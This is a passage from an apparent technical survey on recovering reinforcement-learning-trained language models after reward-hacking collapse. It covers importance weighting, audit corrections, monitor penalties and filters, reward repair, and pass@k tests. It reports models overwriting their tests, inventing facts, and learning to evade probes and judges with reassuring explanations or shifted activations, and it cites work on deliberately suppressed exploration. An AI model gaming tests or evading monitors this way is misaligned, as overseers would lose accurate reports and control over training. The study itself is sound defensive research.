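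The baseline $b$ can be any constant, because its expected contribution is $b$ times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero since the total probability is always 1. The average of the bracketed terms over a batch is therefore an *unbiased* estimate of the true gradient, meaning that its errors average to zero over many batches. The average squared size of those errors is the estimate's *variance*.

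The derivation needs a support condition, which *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states as $\mu(y) > 0$ whenever $\pi(y) > 0$. A mixture always meets this condition, since some of the draws come from the policy itself. A dataset containing only audited honest solutions fails it, because the collapsed policy almost always hacks, and no choice of weights can recover the policy's average reward from that dataset. PrefixRL avoids the problem by updating only on text that the model wrote itself.

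### Exact weights leave the push as small as before

In the example mixture, a tenth of the responses come from a helper that is honest half the time. We assume that the policy and the helper have the same honest solution and the same hack.

| Response | Probability under the policy | Probability under the mixture | Importance weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest solution | 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.002 |
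| Hack | 99.99% | 95.0% | 1.05 |

No importance weight can exceed $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, because the mixture gives every response at least nine tenths of the policy's own probability. The honest solution is 500 times as common in the batch as in the policy's output, so its weight is 1/500. In a group of eight with one honest solution, this weight reduces that solution's effective advantage from +2.65 to about +0.005.

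Importance weighting reduces noise. With a baseline of zero, the variance of a single-draw gradient estimate falls by a factor of about 500, so 20 draws from the mixture are as informative as 10,000 from the policy. But the gradient being estimated is still only about 0.0001, and following it still takes 5,000 units. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, might take larger steps if every prompt were in this state, but in an ordinary batch, prompts with larger gradients would set the scale.

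In *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of the same effect, measuring variety of output instead of honest solutions. They added a term to GRPO's objective that rewarded correct responses sampled at a high temperature, and this kept the policy's output varied. When they importance-weighted those same responses to match the ordinary policy, the variety collapsed. Weighting ordinary samples to match the high-temperature policy preserved it, but this method cannot help find a first honest solution because weights only affect responses that have already been sampled.

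*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with bounded weights converges, but only in the sense that the gradient becomes small at some point during training. A collapsed policy already has a tiny gradient, so the theorem can hold even if the policy never recovers.

### What the policy learns without the weight

Without weights and with a baseline of zero, the helper's part of the update is

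$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{help}}}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Without importance weights, and with rewards of 0 and 1, the gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on the helper's accepted responses. The weight on each response no longer depends on how rarely the policy produces it, but the update now partly trains the policy to imitate the helper. Adding a baseline also pushes the policy somewhat away from the helper's rejected responses.

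The importance weight also gives some protection against new hacks. If the helper has a hack that the policy almost never uses, exact weighting suppresses that hack just as it suppresses the honest solution. Without the weight, if the loophole is open, the policy can learn the hack at full strength whenever a mixed group gives it a positive advantage.

Qu and colleagues could not stabilise LUFFY, Yan and colleagues' method, on human solutions. LUFFY lies between full importance weighting and none. One of the eight responses in each group is a solution by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and each of its tokens gets a weight. Yan and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's probability of every token to 1, so the weight is the policy's own probability $\pi$ of that token. The training signal for the token is then at most $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the advantage, which is tiny for the unfamiliar tokens that make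 the solution worth borrowing. In their experiments, training reinforced borrowed tokens to which the policy already gave a high probability, and the policy's output quickly lost variety.

Their remedy replaces the weight $x$ by $x/(x+0.1)$. The table gives the resulting push on a token's logit for an advantage of 1, calculated from their formula:

| Policy's probability of the token | Full weight | Flattened weight | No weight |
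| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Flattening raises a borrowed token's weight in the update at most tenfold. If the collapsed policy goes wrong at a single token, where it gives the correct choice a probability of 0.0001, the flattened weight is still a thousand times smaller than the weight under imitation. Flattening suits tokens that are uncommon but not nearly impossible, and ordinary mathematical reasoning may contain many of them. LUFFY beat earlier RLVR methods by an average of 6.4 points across six mathematics benchmarks, and it trained Llama-3.1-8B on problems too hard for ordinary reinforcement learning.

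Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, flatten the weights by raising them to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They prove that, after normalisation, the flattened weights are the exact importance weights for a different policy, proportional to $\pi^\alpha\mu^{1-\alpha}$. In the mixture above, that policy is honest 0.01% of the time at $\alpha = 1$, 0.23% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 5% at $\alpha = 0$. A developer who flattens the weights therefore scores responses as if a more helper-like policy had written them.

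*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for dropping the importance weight. The policy attempts a problem, a stronger model comments on the attempt, and the policy tries again. The second attempt is the borrowed sample, and the policy trains on it as a response to the original prompt, without the comments. Weighting made this training unstable under two kinds of clipping, and dropping the weight worked better. Trained without the weight, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 80% of a set of logic puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 37% after ordinary GRPO. In mathematics the gain was small, from 53% to 55% on the MATH500 benchmark.

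Song, Chen and colleagues attribute the instability to variance. They drew these samples from the second-attempt policy alone, so the weights had no upper limit. When a collapsed policy still contributes most of its own batch, the mixture limits the weights, and variance is a weak reason to avoid weighting. The stronger reason is that weighting cancels the benefit of borrowing.

Two other parts of their work matter for any developer who drops importance weighting. Imitating only the correct second attempts did worse than also learning from the failed ones. They also subtracted the success rate of first attempts from the reward, instead of that of second attempts, because a helper that always succeeds would otherwise give every response an advantage of zero.

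### Estimating an honest policy from hacked data

Weighting fails in the opposite way if the data come from the collapsed policy and the policy of interest is honest. This could happen if a developer reused logs from the collapsed period to train or evaluate a repaired model. For the all-honest policy, each honest solution in the logs has a weight of 10,000 and each hack has a weight of zero. The estimate of the honest policy's reward is still unbiased, but with 1,000 logged responses, it is zero 90% of the time and ten times the maximum reward 9% of the time.

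The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the batch size when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues explain that the variance of a weighted gradient is roughly the variance for one response divided by $n_{\text{eff}}$, provided that weights and gradients are only weakly related. For $n$ logged responses and the all-honest target, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about $n/10{,}000$.

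A measured effective sample size can be badly misleading here. Suppose the trained policy has recovered to 50% honest solutions while the logs still come from the collapsed policy. Each honest solution then has a weight of 5,000 and each hack a weight of 0.5, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ should be about $n/2{,}500$. But if a batch contains no honest solutions, all its weights are equal and the formula returns the full batch size, its maximum, even though the batch has none of the solutions the developer needs.

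### Weights multiply over tokens

A response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the log of each token's ratio is 0.01, a difference of about 1%, the ratios multiply to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, over 1,000 tokens. Differences that vary in sign do less harm because they partly cancel. If the log ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01, the effective sample size stays near 90% of the batch. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls to about 0.005%.

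For this reason, few language-model recipes use the exact product. GRPO and many of its variants weight each token by its own ratio, as *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. Song, Chen and colleagues show that this is a first-order approximation of the sequence weight, accurate only while the log ratios are small. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the approximation gives 11 instead of 22,000. Token weights correct for the choice of each token but don't account for the fact that the preceding tokens may have come from another policy.

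After a collapse, that omission could matter a great deal. Suppose the policy and the helper differ only in the first token, which determines whether the response solves the problem or hacks. An exact weight multiplies the whole borrowed solution by 0.002. Token weights multiply only the first token by 0.002 and leave the rest at 1, so training would strongly reinforce finishing an honest solution but barely reinforce starting one. If the difference is instead spread equally over 14 tokens, each gets a weight of about 0.64 and is still substantially reinforced. This is an inference from the formula, but it means two developers who both say they use importance weights could get very different results.

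### Truncation, clipping and effective sample size

Most experiments on importance weighting involve stale or mismatched samplers. To save time, many training systems generate responses with a copy of the model that is several updates old, or with software that rounds numbers slightly differently than the trainer does. Neither these experiments nor the ones on borrowed solutions above include a known loophole, so none of their results are about reward hacking.

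In February 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a sampler that lagged ten updates behind the policy. They used exact sequence weights *truncated* at 8, so any larger weight counted as 8. The effective sample size fell first, then the trained policy moved abruptly away from the sampler, and accuracy collapsed. In a separate test on a smaller model, they tried truncating large weights and discarding responses that had them, at thresholds of 2 and 8. Truncating sequence weights at 8 delayed the collapse longest, but neither method reliably prevented it.

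Their own method scales the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size and chooses the baseline that minimises variance. With a lag of ten updates, it reached 71.6% on MATH500 in about two thirds of the computing time that training without a lag took to reach 72.0%. It remained stable with a lag of 128. Training with a fixed low learning rate was also stable, but slower and less accurate.

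TETPO also controls effective sample size, using an exponent that flattens the weights in each group of responses just enough to reach a chosen value. In October 2026, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues reported that it averaged 44.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with a lag of 32 updates, compared with 42.3% for the best competing method and 34.2% for GRPO.

These controls guard against weights that are too large, but a borrowed honest solution has a weight that is too small. A group with seven hacks weighted 1.05 each and one honest solution weighted 0.002 has an effective sample size of 7 out of 8. TETPO would not change these weights unless its target for effective sample size were above 87%, and neither would truncating weights at 8. The clipping in PPO and GRPO stops an update once a ratio has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours, so it does not affect a response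 with a positive advantage and a low ratio. A two-sided clip that raises every weight to at least 0.8 would multiply the honest solution's weight by 400, which would mostly turn the correction back into imitation.

With hacked logs, the same controls suppress the useful data. If a logged honest solution has a weight of 5,000 under a half-recovered policy, truncating at 8 removes more than 99.8% of that weight. In a batch of 512 responses with only one honest solution, the learning-rate rule would also cut the step to about a twentieth of its size. Both controls are reasonable when an estimate rests on a single example, but they make recovery from weighted old logs slow.

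### How far apart the two policies can be

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured where weighting stops working. They trained small Qwen3 models on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. A stale sampler kept its initial parameters throughout, while a second sampler was up to date but stored its parameters at low precision. The weighted runs used token weights truncated at 2. Test accuracy at the end was:

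| Model and sampler | Before training | No weights | Truncated token weights | Training on its own samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, low precision | 8.2% | 26.4% | 43.2% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, stale | 8.2% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, stale | 33.4% | not tested | 0.5% | 57.6% |

On the larger model, the effective sample size fell below half the batch at step 11, just as the weighted run began to drift away from ordinary training. The average log ratio per token was then only −0.15, but even that would give a 100-token response a sequence weight of about one in three million. Exact sequence weights would therefore have become useless much earlier.

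Their remedy combines clipping with a correction for rounding differences, and copies the current model to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. With it, the larger model reached 51.9% accuracy. Without the copying, two of three runs fell below their starting accuracy while the usual measure of drift stayed normal. That measure was computed on text from the stale sampler, which almost never produced the tokens the policy had shifted towards. Effective sample size is also computed only on sampled text, so it can be perfect for a batch of hacks.

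Copying the trained model to the sampler makes sense when the sampler is out of date by accident. Doing the same to a helper would replace it with the collapsed policy, and training would again lack honest solutions to learn from.

*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues for removing the ratio altogether. In GRPO, the ratio scales each token's update and determines when the algorithm clips. The researchers removed these functions one at a time while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles with two updates per batch. Training was almost unchanged without the scaling but became unstable without the clipping. The scaling was also unnecessary in three variants of GRPO, one of which also trained well without clipping.

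Zhang and colleagues then replaced the ratio with a simpler rule that skips any response whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15 under the current policy. It matched GRPO in about 15% less time and stayed stable with up to 16 updates per batch. They expect the rule to perform worse when the sampler is much further from the policy, because the bias from omitting the weight grows with that distance.

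The rule could backfire after a collapse. The 500-token honest solution that would get nearly the same perplexity bonus as a hack has an average log-probability of about −0.018 per token, so the rule would skip it, along with nearly all the hacks. The rule would skip fewer honest solutions from a policy that has many ways of writing them.

The October and November results conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different gaps between policies. Zhang and colleagues reuse fresh responses for only a few updates, so the policy being trained stays close to the one that produced them and the weights stay near 1. Li, Zhou and Lan let the gap grow until training failed without the weights and, on the larger model, failed with them too. A collapsed policy and an honest helper start much further apart, since the helper is 5,000 times as likely to give an honest solution. At that distance,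 a developer who wants the policy to change has to accept some imitation of the helper. It is safer to drop the weights only on borrowed solutions that have passed an audit, and to keep the weights on the policy's own older samples, where the aim is still to measure what that policy does.

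## The case for repairing the reward first

Borrowed solutions, exploration bonuses and importance weights all change which responses a collapsed policy learns from. While the loophole is open, none of them makes the verifier reward an honest solution more than a hack. Even if half the responses in a group were honest solutions and half were hacks, every advantage would be zero. On this view, coverage does not matter until the developer repairs the reward.

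Moya and colleagues provide the strongest support for repairing the reward first. They prove that nothing a developer can log during ordinary training can compensate for a verifier that accepts hacks, and then identify what extra information could compensate for it.

### Why the training record cannot expose hacks

The argument assumes that the developer has a complete record of the run, including every prompt, response and verifier score and the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. The record lacks only outside information about which accepted responses are correct. A *labelling* specifies, for every accepted response, whether it is correct.

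Training never uses the labelling. Two runs with the same starting policy and random choices but different labellings therefore draw the same first batch. The verifier gives that batch the same scores in both runs, so the update and the second batch are also the same. By induction, the two records match at every step.

By Proposition 4.1, a monitor that uses only the record raises its alarm equally often under a labelling in which every accepted response is correct and under one in which some are hacks. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate.

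Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help a monitor find them. Moya and colleagues prove this (Proposition 4.2) by swapping the labels, so that every correct accepted response becomes a hack and every hack becomes correct. Both labellings contain hacks, and the records are still the same under each. Any prediction about an accepted response is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so the monitor errs at least half the time under at least one of them.

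A developer might settle for an update rule that makes hacks rarer without making honest solutions rarer. Proposition 4.3 also rules out this weaker guarantee, because after the swap the same update makes honest solutions rarer and fails to reduce hacks.

In the running example, the collapsed policy has the same record as one that solves the prompt 99.99% of the time and hacks once in 10,000 responses. A rule that favoured the rare response would help the collapsed policy recover but damage the mostly honest one, which is a risk with novelty bonuses.

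Penalties for moving away from a reference policy, or for large gradients, depend only on the policy, the reference and the verifier, so they fail under the swap too. Moya and colleagues illustrated this in a small simulation where the two kinds of accepted response started equally common. With no penalty, every recorded update reduced hacks without reducing correct responses under the first labelling, and none did under the second. With the strongest gradient penalty, no update did so under the first labelling, and fewer than a quarter did under the second.

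The propositions rule out only guarantees that hold for every labelling. A penalty can still work on a particular task, as the gradient penalty did for Ackermann and colleagues in school mathematics. Anyone who reads a program that replaces its own tests can see that it is a hack, but that knowledge comes from outside the record.

### Correcting the update with audits

Suppose the policy produces an honest solution with probability $p$ and a hack with probability $h$, so that the probability of acceptance is $a = p + h$. Ordinary training follows the gradient $\nabla a$. By auditing some accepted responses to find out which are hacks, the developer can also estimate $\nabla h$, the direction in which hacks become more likely. If each accepted response has a known probability $\rho$ of being audited, the developer weights each audited hack by $1/\rho$ to account for unaudited hacks.

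Subtracting a multiple of $\nabla h$ from the update would discourage hacks. It could also discourage honest solutions, because the two share parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore first remove the part of $\nabla h$ that points along $\nabla a$:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \nabla a - \lambda k, \qquad k = \nabla h - \frac{\nabla a \cdot \nabla h}{\lVert \nabla a \rVert^2}\,\nabla a$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Since $k$ is at right angles to $\nabla a$, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Acceptance is the sum of $p$ and $h$, so whatever the correction takes from the growth of hacks, it adds to the growth of honest solutions. If the audits cover all hacks, hacks decline and honest solutions increase whenever

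$$\lambda \lVert k \rVert^2 > \nabla a \cdot \nabla h$$

that is, whenever the correction outweighs the verifier's own push towards hacks.

They tested this *projected audit correction* on the digit-replacement task in which GRPO had taught Qwen2-0.5B to copy a faulty hint. Each run lasted 20 rounds:

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
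| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With unprojected correction | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With unprojected correction | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took only 72 audits per run on average in the version with projection. The projection mattered less than the audits. It raised correctness sooner, to 85% after five rounds compared with 66% without it, but both versions ended with about the same correctness.

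These runs began with 30.5% correct answers, so they show that audits can prevent a collapse, but reversing one is harder. In the running example the verifier accepts everything, so $\nabla a$ is zero and the correction becomes $-\lambda\nabla h$. This equals $\lambda\nabla p$, the gradient of a fully repaired reward multiplied by $\lambda$. Recovery would take about $5{,}000/\lambda$ units of time with exact gradients, but a sampled estimate would be zero whenever a fully audited group contained only hacks. Each of Moya and colleagues' runs sampled 320 responses, and that many samples from the collapsed policy would have a 3% chance of including an honest solution.

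### Audits have to cover the hacks

In the language-model runs, every accepted response had some chance of an audit. Moya and colleagues also trained a small neural network to choose among 48 possible responses to each of eight prompts, and this time they fixed in advance which responses would be audited. They varied the audited share of accepted responses from none to all. When the audits reached few of the hacks, the policy still hacked often at the end of training, but with broader audits hacking fell almost to zero.

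Training against the hacks that audits find reduces other hacks only if its effect generalizes to them. Suppose a collapsed policy has 100 distinct hacks, each with a probability of about 1%, and honest solutions with a total probability of 0.01%. Audits identify 99 of the hacks, and training eliminates them. If their probability spreads over the remaining responses in proportion, the policy still hacks 99% of the time, using the one hack the audits missed, but honest solutions are about 100 times as common as before.

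Suppressing hacks also requires coverage, because audits must cover every hack the policy might move to. This is closer to all-policy concentrability, a much harder condition to meet than covering one good policy, which can be enough to learn a task. The parallel is an inference, and it is weaker where hacks are similar enough that correcting one generalizes to the others.

### A model that learns to overwrite its tests

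Auditing every kind of hack takes a lot of work, so developers often use an automated *monitor*, which takes less but can be wrong. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, released an open environment for studying such monitors. In it, Qwen3-4B solves LeetCode problems with the same rewards and overwritable `run_tests()` as the models Wu and Tang trained. The prompt mentions that `run_tests()` will evaluate the code but doesn't suggest replacing it.

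Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. In preliminary runs of 200 steps, hacking took hold after about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained model hacked on 79% of test problems. In another 14% of responses, it solved the problem but still overwrote the tests. Some replacement tests did nothing, and others printed results without checking them.

Some loopholes are harder to learn. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless prompted to look for hacks.

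The preliminary experiments compared three interventions, with three runs per setting. A penalty subtracts 3, the full reward for passing, from the reward of every response the monitor flags. A filter drops flagged responses from the update. Inoculation prompting only adds a request for hacking to the training prompt, so it needs no monitor.

With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with the filter, and both models solved more test problems than one trained without the loophole. The gap between penalty and filter widened with realistic monitors. When the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, none of the three penalised runs learned to hack, but one of the three filtered runs did. With a language model as judge, two of three filtered runs learned to hack.

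Filtering reduced coding ability less than penalties did, with filtered models solving 2.3 percentage points more problems at equal monitor accuracy. Inoculation prompting led to little hacking in some runs and almost total hacking in others, and the prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced ability the most. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the best interventions matched the performance of training without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

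### What a penalty and a filter do to a group of hacks

When all eight responses in a GRPO group are hacks, a perfect monitor flags all eight. The penalty then lowers every reward by the same amount, which leaves every advantage at zero, and the filter removes every response, so the policy gets no update from that group under either method.

If the monitor misses one hack in a group of eight, the penalty gives that hack an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks at random misses at least one hack in 57% of such groups. Random misses favour no particular kind of hack, so these updates roughly cancel over many groups. But if the monitor regularly misses hacks with a reassuring comment, the updates add up and the policy learns to write the comment. A filter doesn't create this pressure within the group, because the missed hacks all earn the same reward.

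If one of the eight hacks is replaced with an honest solution and the monitor is again perfect, the penalty gives the honest solution an advantage of +2.65, the same as a repaired reward would. The filter removes the seven hacks, which leaves the honest solution alone in its group with an advantage of zero. Its advantage would be positive only if a rejected answer remained in the group. The collapsed policy in the running example produces no rejected answers, so filtering alone could never reverse the collapse.

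Filtering also has its own failure mode when a policy still produces rejected answers. A hack that the monitor misses gets a higher reward than those answers, and so a positive advantage. As the filter removes more of the batch, missed hacks make up a larger share of what remains. In some of the preliminary runs, hacking spread within a few steps once this happened.

### Monitors that the policy learns to evade

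Wong and colleagues' main experiments, which used ten runs of 400 steps per setting, are less encouraging than the preliminary ones. When they penalised responses flagged by a standard probe or judge, the policy still learned to hack in most runs. One likely reason for the difference is that the preliminary probe was trained on examples of test tampering, including this loophole, whereas the later one was trained on relevant datasets from outside this environment.

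A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy by randomly flipping correct labels. The simulated monitors did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the policy cannot exploit random errors.

Real monitors have exploitable weaknesses. During training with a judge's penalty, the share of hacks followed by an explanation of the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's errors, so these tricks explain only part of the evasion. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues checked most closely, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses, so a second language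 model is a weak substitute for an audit.

In runs with a probe, the policy first found hacks that the probe already missed. Later, the policy's activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores, although training used only the reward, not the probe's gradient. Filtering completely prevented this shift, as the calculation for a group of hacks would suggest, but some filtered runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

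Weak penalties failed to suppress hacking. Stronger ones worked better but led to more evasion. In the harshest setting, which scaled the penalty to the monitor's score and doubled its weight, the policy ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Models trained against GLM 5.1, the more capable judge, solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had been about equally accurate before training. Wong and colleagues also applied their design changes, including a more sensitive threshold and easier problems, to biography writing, where the model hacked by inventing facts. The changes lowered the hacking rate by 86 percentage points with a strong judge, but by only 9 with a probe.

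### When honest attempts stop paying

A monitor can also make honest work unprofitable. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns 0.8 on average, while an attempt to solve the problem earns about 1.25 if it succeeds 35% of the time. The attempt's average includes false alarms, which cost 3 points in one attempt out of ten. For a success rate of $s$, it works out at

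$$0.5 + 3s - 0.3 = 0.2 + 3s$$

so honest attempts pay better only if more than 20% of them succeed. Below that rate, hacking pays better even though the monitor catches nine hacks in ten. A penalty of 4 would remove the threshold, since a hack would then average −0.1 and a failed attempt 0.1, but a larger penalty also adds to the pressure to evade.

In their experiments, coverage of honest solutions also affected whether a policy collapsed in the first place. On the standard problems, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, all ten runs without a monitor learned to hack. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, six of ten learned to hack, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

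After a collapse, hacks far outnumber honest solutions. In the running example, the policy produces one honest solution in 10,000 responses, so a 90% accurate monitor lets through about 1,000 hacks and has a 90% chance of letting through the honest solution. If flagged responses earn 0 and the errors are random, an honest solution still earns 0.9 on average and a hack 0.1. With exact gradients, recovery then takes about 6,250 units of time instead of 5,000.

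Systematic errors are far worse. If the monitor always misses one form of hack, that hack earns 1 while the honest solution earns 0.9, so the reward favors hacking again. A monitor could also flag the honest solution every time, for instance because it has rarely seen such responses. Training would then eliminate the honest solution, and drawing more samples would not help. Because the batch contains so few honest solutions, flagging them all would barely change the monitor's overall accuracy, so a developer should audit accepted and flagged responses separately.

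### Repairing the reward itself

A developer can also correct the reward function and then train on the corrected version. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this for simulated control tasks, using comparisons between pairs of behaviours as feedback. The method keeps the designer's original reward and adds a learned correction, on the assumption that the original is wrong in only a few situations.

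Each round trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its behaviour with that of a reference policy. A person then picks the better of each pair, and a neural network learns a correction to the reward that makes the total agree with those choices. Many corrections would fit, so two extra terms narrow them down. The first keeps the correction near zero where the original reward already ranked the pair correctly. The second applies where the ranking was wrong and keeps the correction near zero on the better behaviour, so the repair mostly lowers the reward of the worse one.

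Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks known for reward hacking. In one, self-driving cars blocked a motorway slip road because the reward measured average speed. The method matched or beat every alternative on all four and ended with better policies than the reference. However, the comparisons came from a simulation of the true reward, not from people.

Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked. When half of the comparisons instead paired the trained policy's behaviour with itself, learning became slower or less stable in several tasks, though one eventually improved. These results suggest that a developer could begin to repair a reward by comparing hacks with ordinary failures, before finding any honest solution, although applying them to language models is an inference.

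Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards. These policies performed nearly optimally in the traffic, pandemic and insulin-dosing tasks. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, the pandemic policy improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. A repaired reward can therefore contain loopholes that only further training exposes, and they advise training new policies for about as long as the repair process did.

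### A correct reward still needs a sample

Wong and colleagues intervened from the first step of training, when the model solved about a fifth of its problems and almost never hacked. Their results support repairing the reward early, but they provide little evidence about repairing it after a collapse. In the running example, even a perfect repair leaves GRPO with a signal in only one in 1,250 groups of eight responses.

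The earlier formula for recovery time, $1/(2\Delta p)$ for small $p$, puts the two requirements together, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the honest solution's reward and the hack's. For a policy that chooses between one honest solution and one hack, with exact gradients, the time to reach even odds is:

| Starting policy | Loophole open ($\Delta = 0$) | Verifier catches one hack in ten ($\Delta = 0.1$) | Loophole closed ($\Delta = 1$) |
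| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed, 0.01% honest | never | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Base model's rate, 5% honest | never | 120 | 12 |

The first column supports repairing the reward first, since better coverage makes no difference there. Once the verifier catches even a tenth of the hacks, coverage matters more than further repair. Completing the repair then makes recovery ten times faster, while restoring the base model's rate of honest solutions makes it about 400 times faster. If the collapse had driven $p$ to zero, every entry in the first row would be "never", however good the repair.

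## Are honest solutions lost after collapse, or only rarely sampled?

The recovery times above assume that a collapsed policy still produces an honest solution once in 10,000 responses. At that rate, a developer who has repaired the reward can rely on drawing more samples and on reference resets. If the rate is closer to one in a billion, those methods are useless in practice, and the honest solutions must come from another source.

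In a middle case, the model can still solve the problem but almost never tries, because training taught it to begin every response with a hack. A different prompt or an honest opening might bring back this suppressed ability. *Exploration Hacking* uses models fine-tuned to underperform to show that models can also learn to hold back exploration during reinforcement learning, so a low rate of honest samples doesn't necessarily mean the model can't solve the problem.

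### What a run of failures can rule out

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the softmax function gives every token, and therefore every finite response, a nonzero probability. Honest solutions can be "lost" after collapse only in the sense that they become too rare to find in the number of samples a developer can practically draw.

The natural test is pass@k at large k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a policy solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts, its single-attempt accuracy looks like zero, but 8,192 attempts have an 81% chance of including a success. Running the test on the same problems before and after training shows which ones the model has stopped solving.

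Failures only put an upper limit on the success probability $p$. All $n$ independent samples fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives the 95% confidence bound

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Samples, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Equivalent to one success in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 4.6% | 22 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 340 |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 2,700 |
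| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

It therefore takes about 30,000 straight failures on one prompt to conclude that a policy does worse than the one in the running example. No feasible number of failures can distinguish a success rate of one in a billion from a rate of zero.

Sampling settings can make a rare solution look lost. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and with a top-p cutoff of 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens. Suppose a collapsed policy goes wrong at a single token, where the honest choice has a probability of 0.0001. The temperature alone reduces that probability to about one in 4.6 million, and the cutoff reduces it to zero. A test for lost ability should therefore use a temperature of 1 and no cutoff.

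Large samples also produce false successes. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. An audit that wrongly passes one hack in 1,000 will also count about eight of 8,192 hacks as honest solutions.

### Evidence that training shrinks the set of solvable problems

Wu and colleagues' analysis, first released in July 2025, compares each trained model with the model it started from, question by question. It counts a question as solved if any sample passes. For the models in the table, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples for each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other questions.

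| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses outnumbered gains for every model tested. Sampling noise alone would make the two roughly equal, so it could explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but it cannot explain 175 against 48. Some of the lost questions may have been solved only by lucky guesses before training, which became less likely as training made the final answers less varied. These models could still solve 93% to 99% of the questions they had been able to solve before training.

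The curves for single tasks are more informative than the totals. On a task called `power_function`, a ProRL model solved 90% of questions within eight attempts and still only 90% within 1,024. Its base model did worse on the first attempt but solved every question within 32. After training, then, 1,024 attempts did not find solutions to a tenth of the questions, though the base model had found them easily. A small sampling budget can also make solutions seem absent when they are only rare. On a dice task, the base model solved nothing in four attempts, about half the questions in 1,024 and all of them in 8,192.

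The ProRL recipe includes reference resets, so resets do not guarantee that every solution survives. Measuring how many more solutions survive because of the resets would require a matching run without them.

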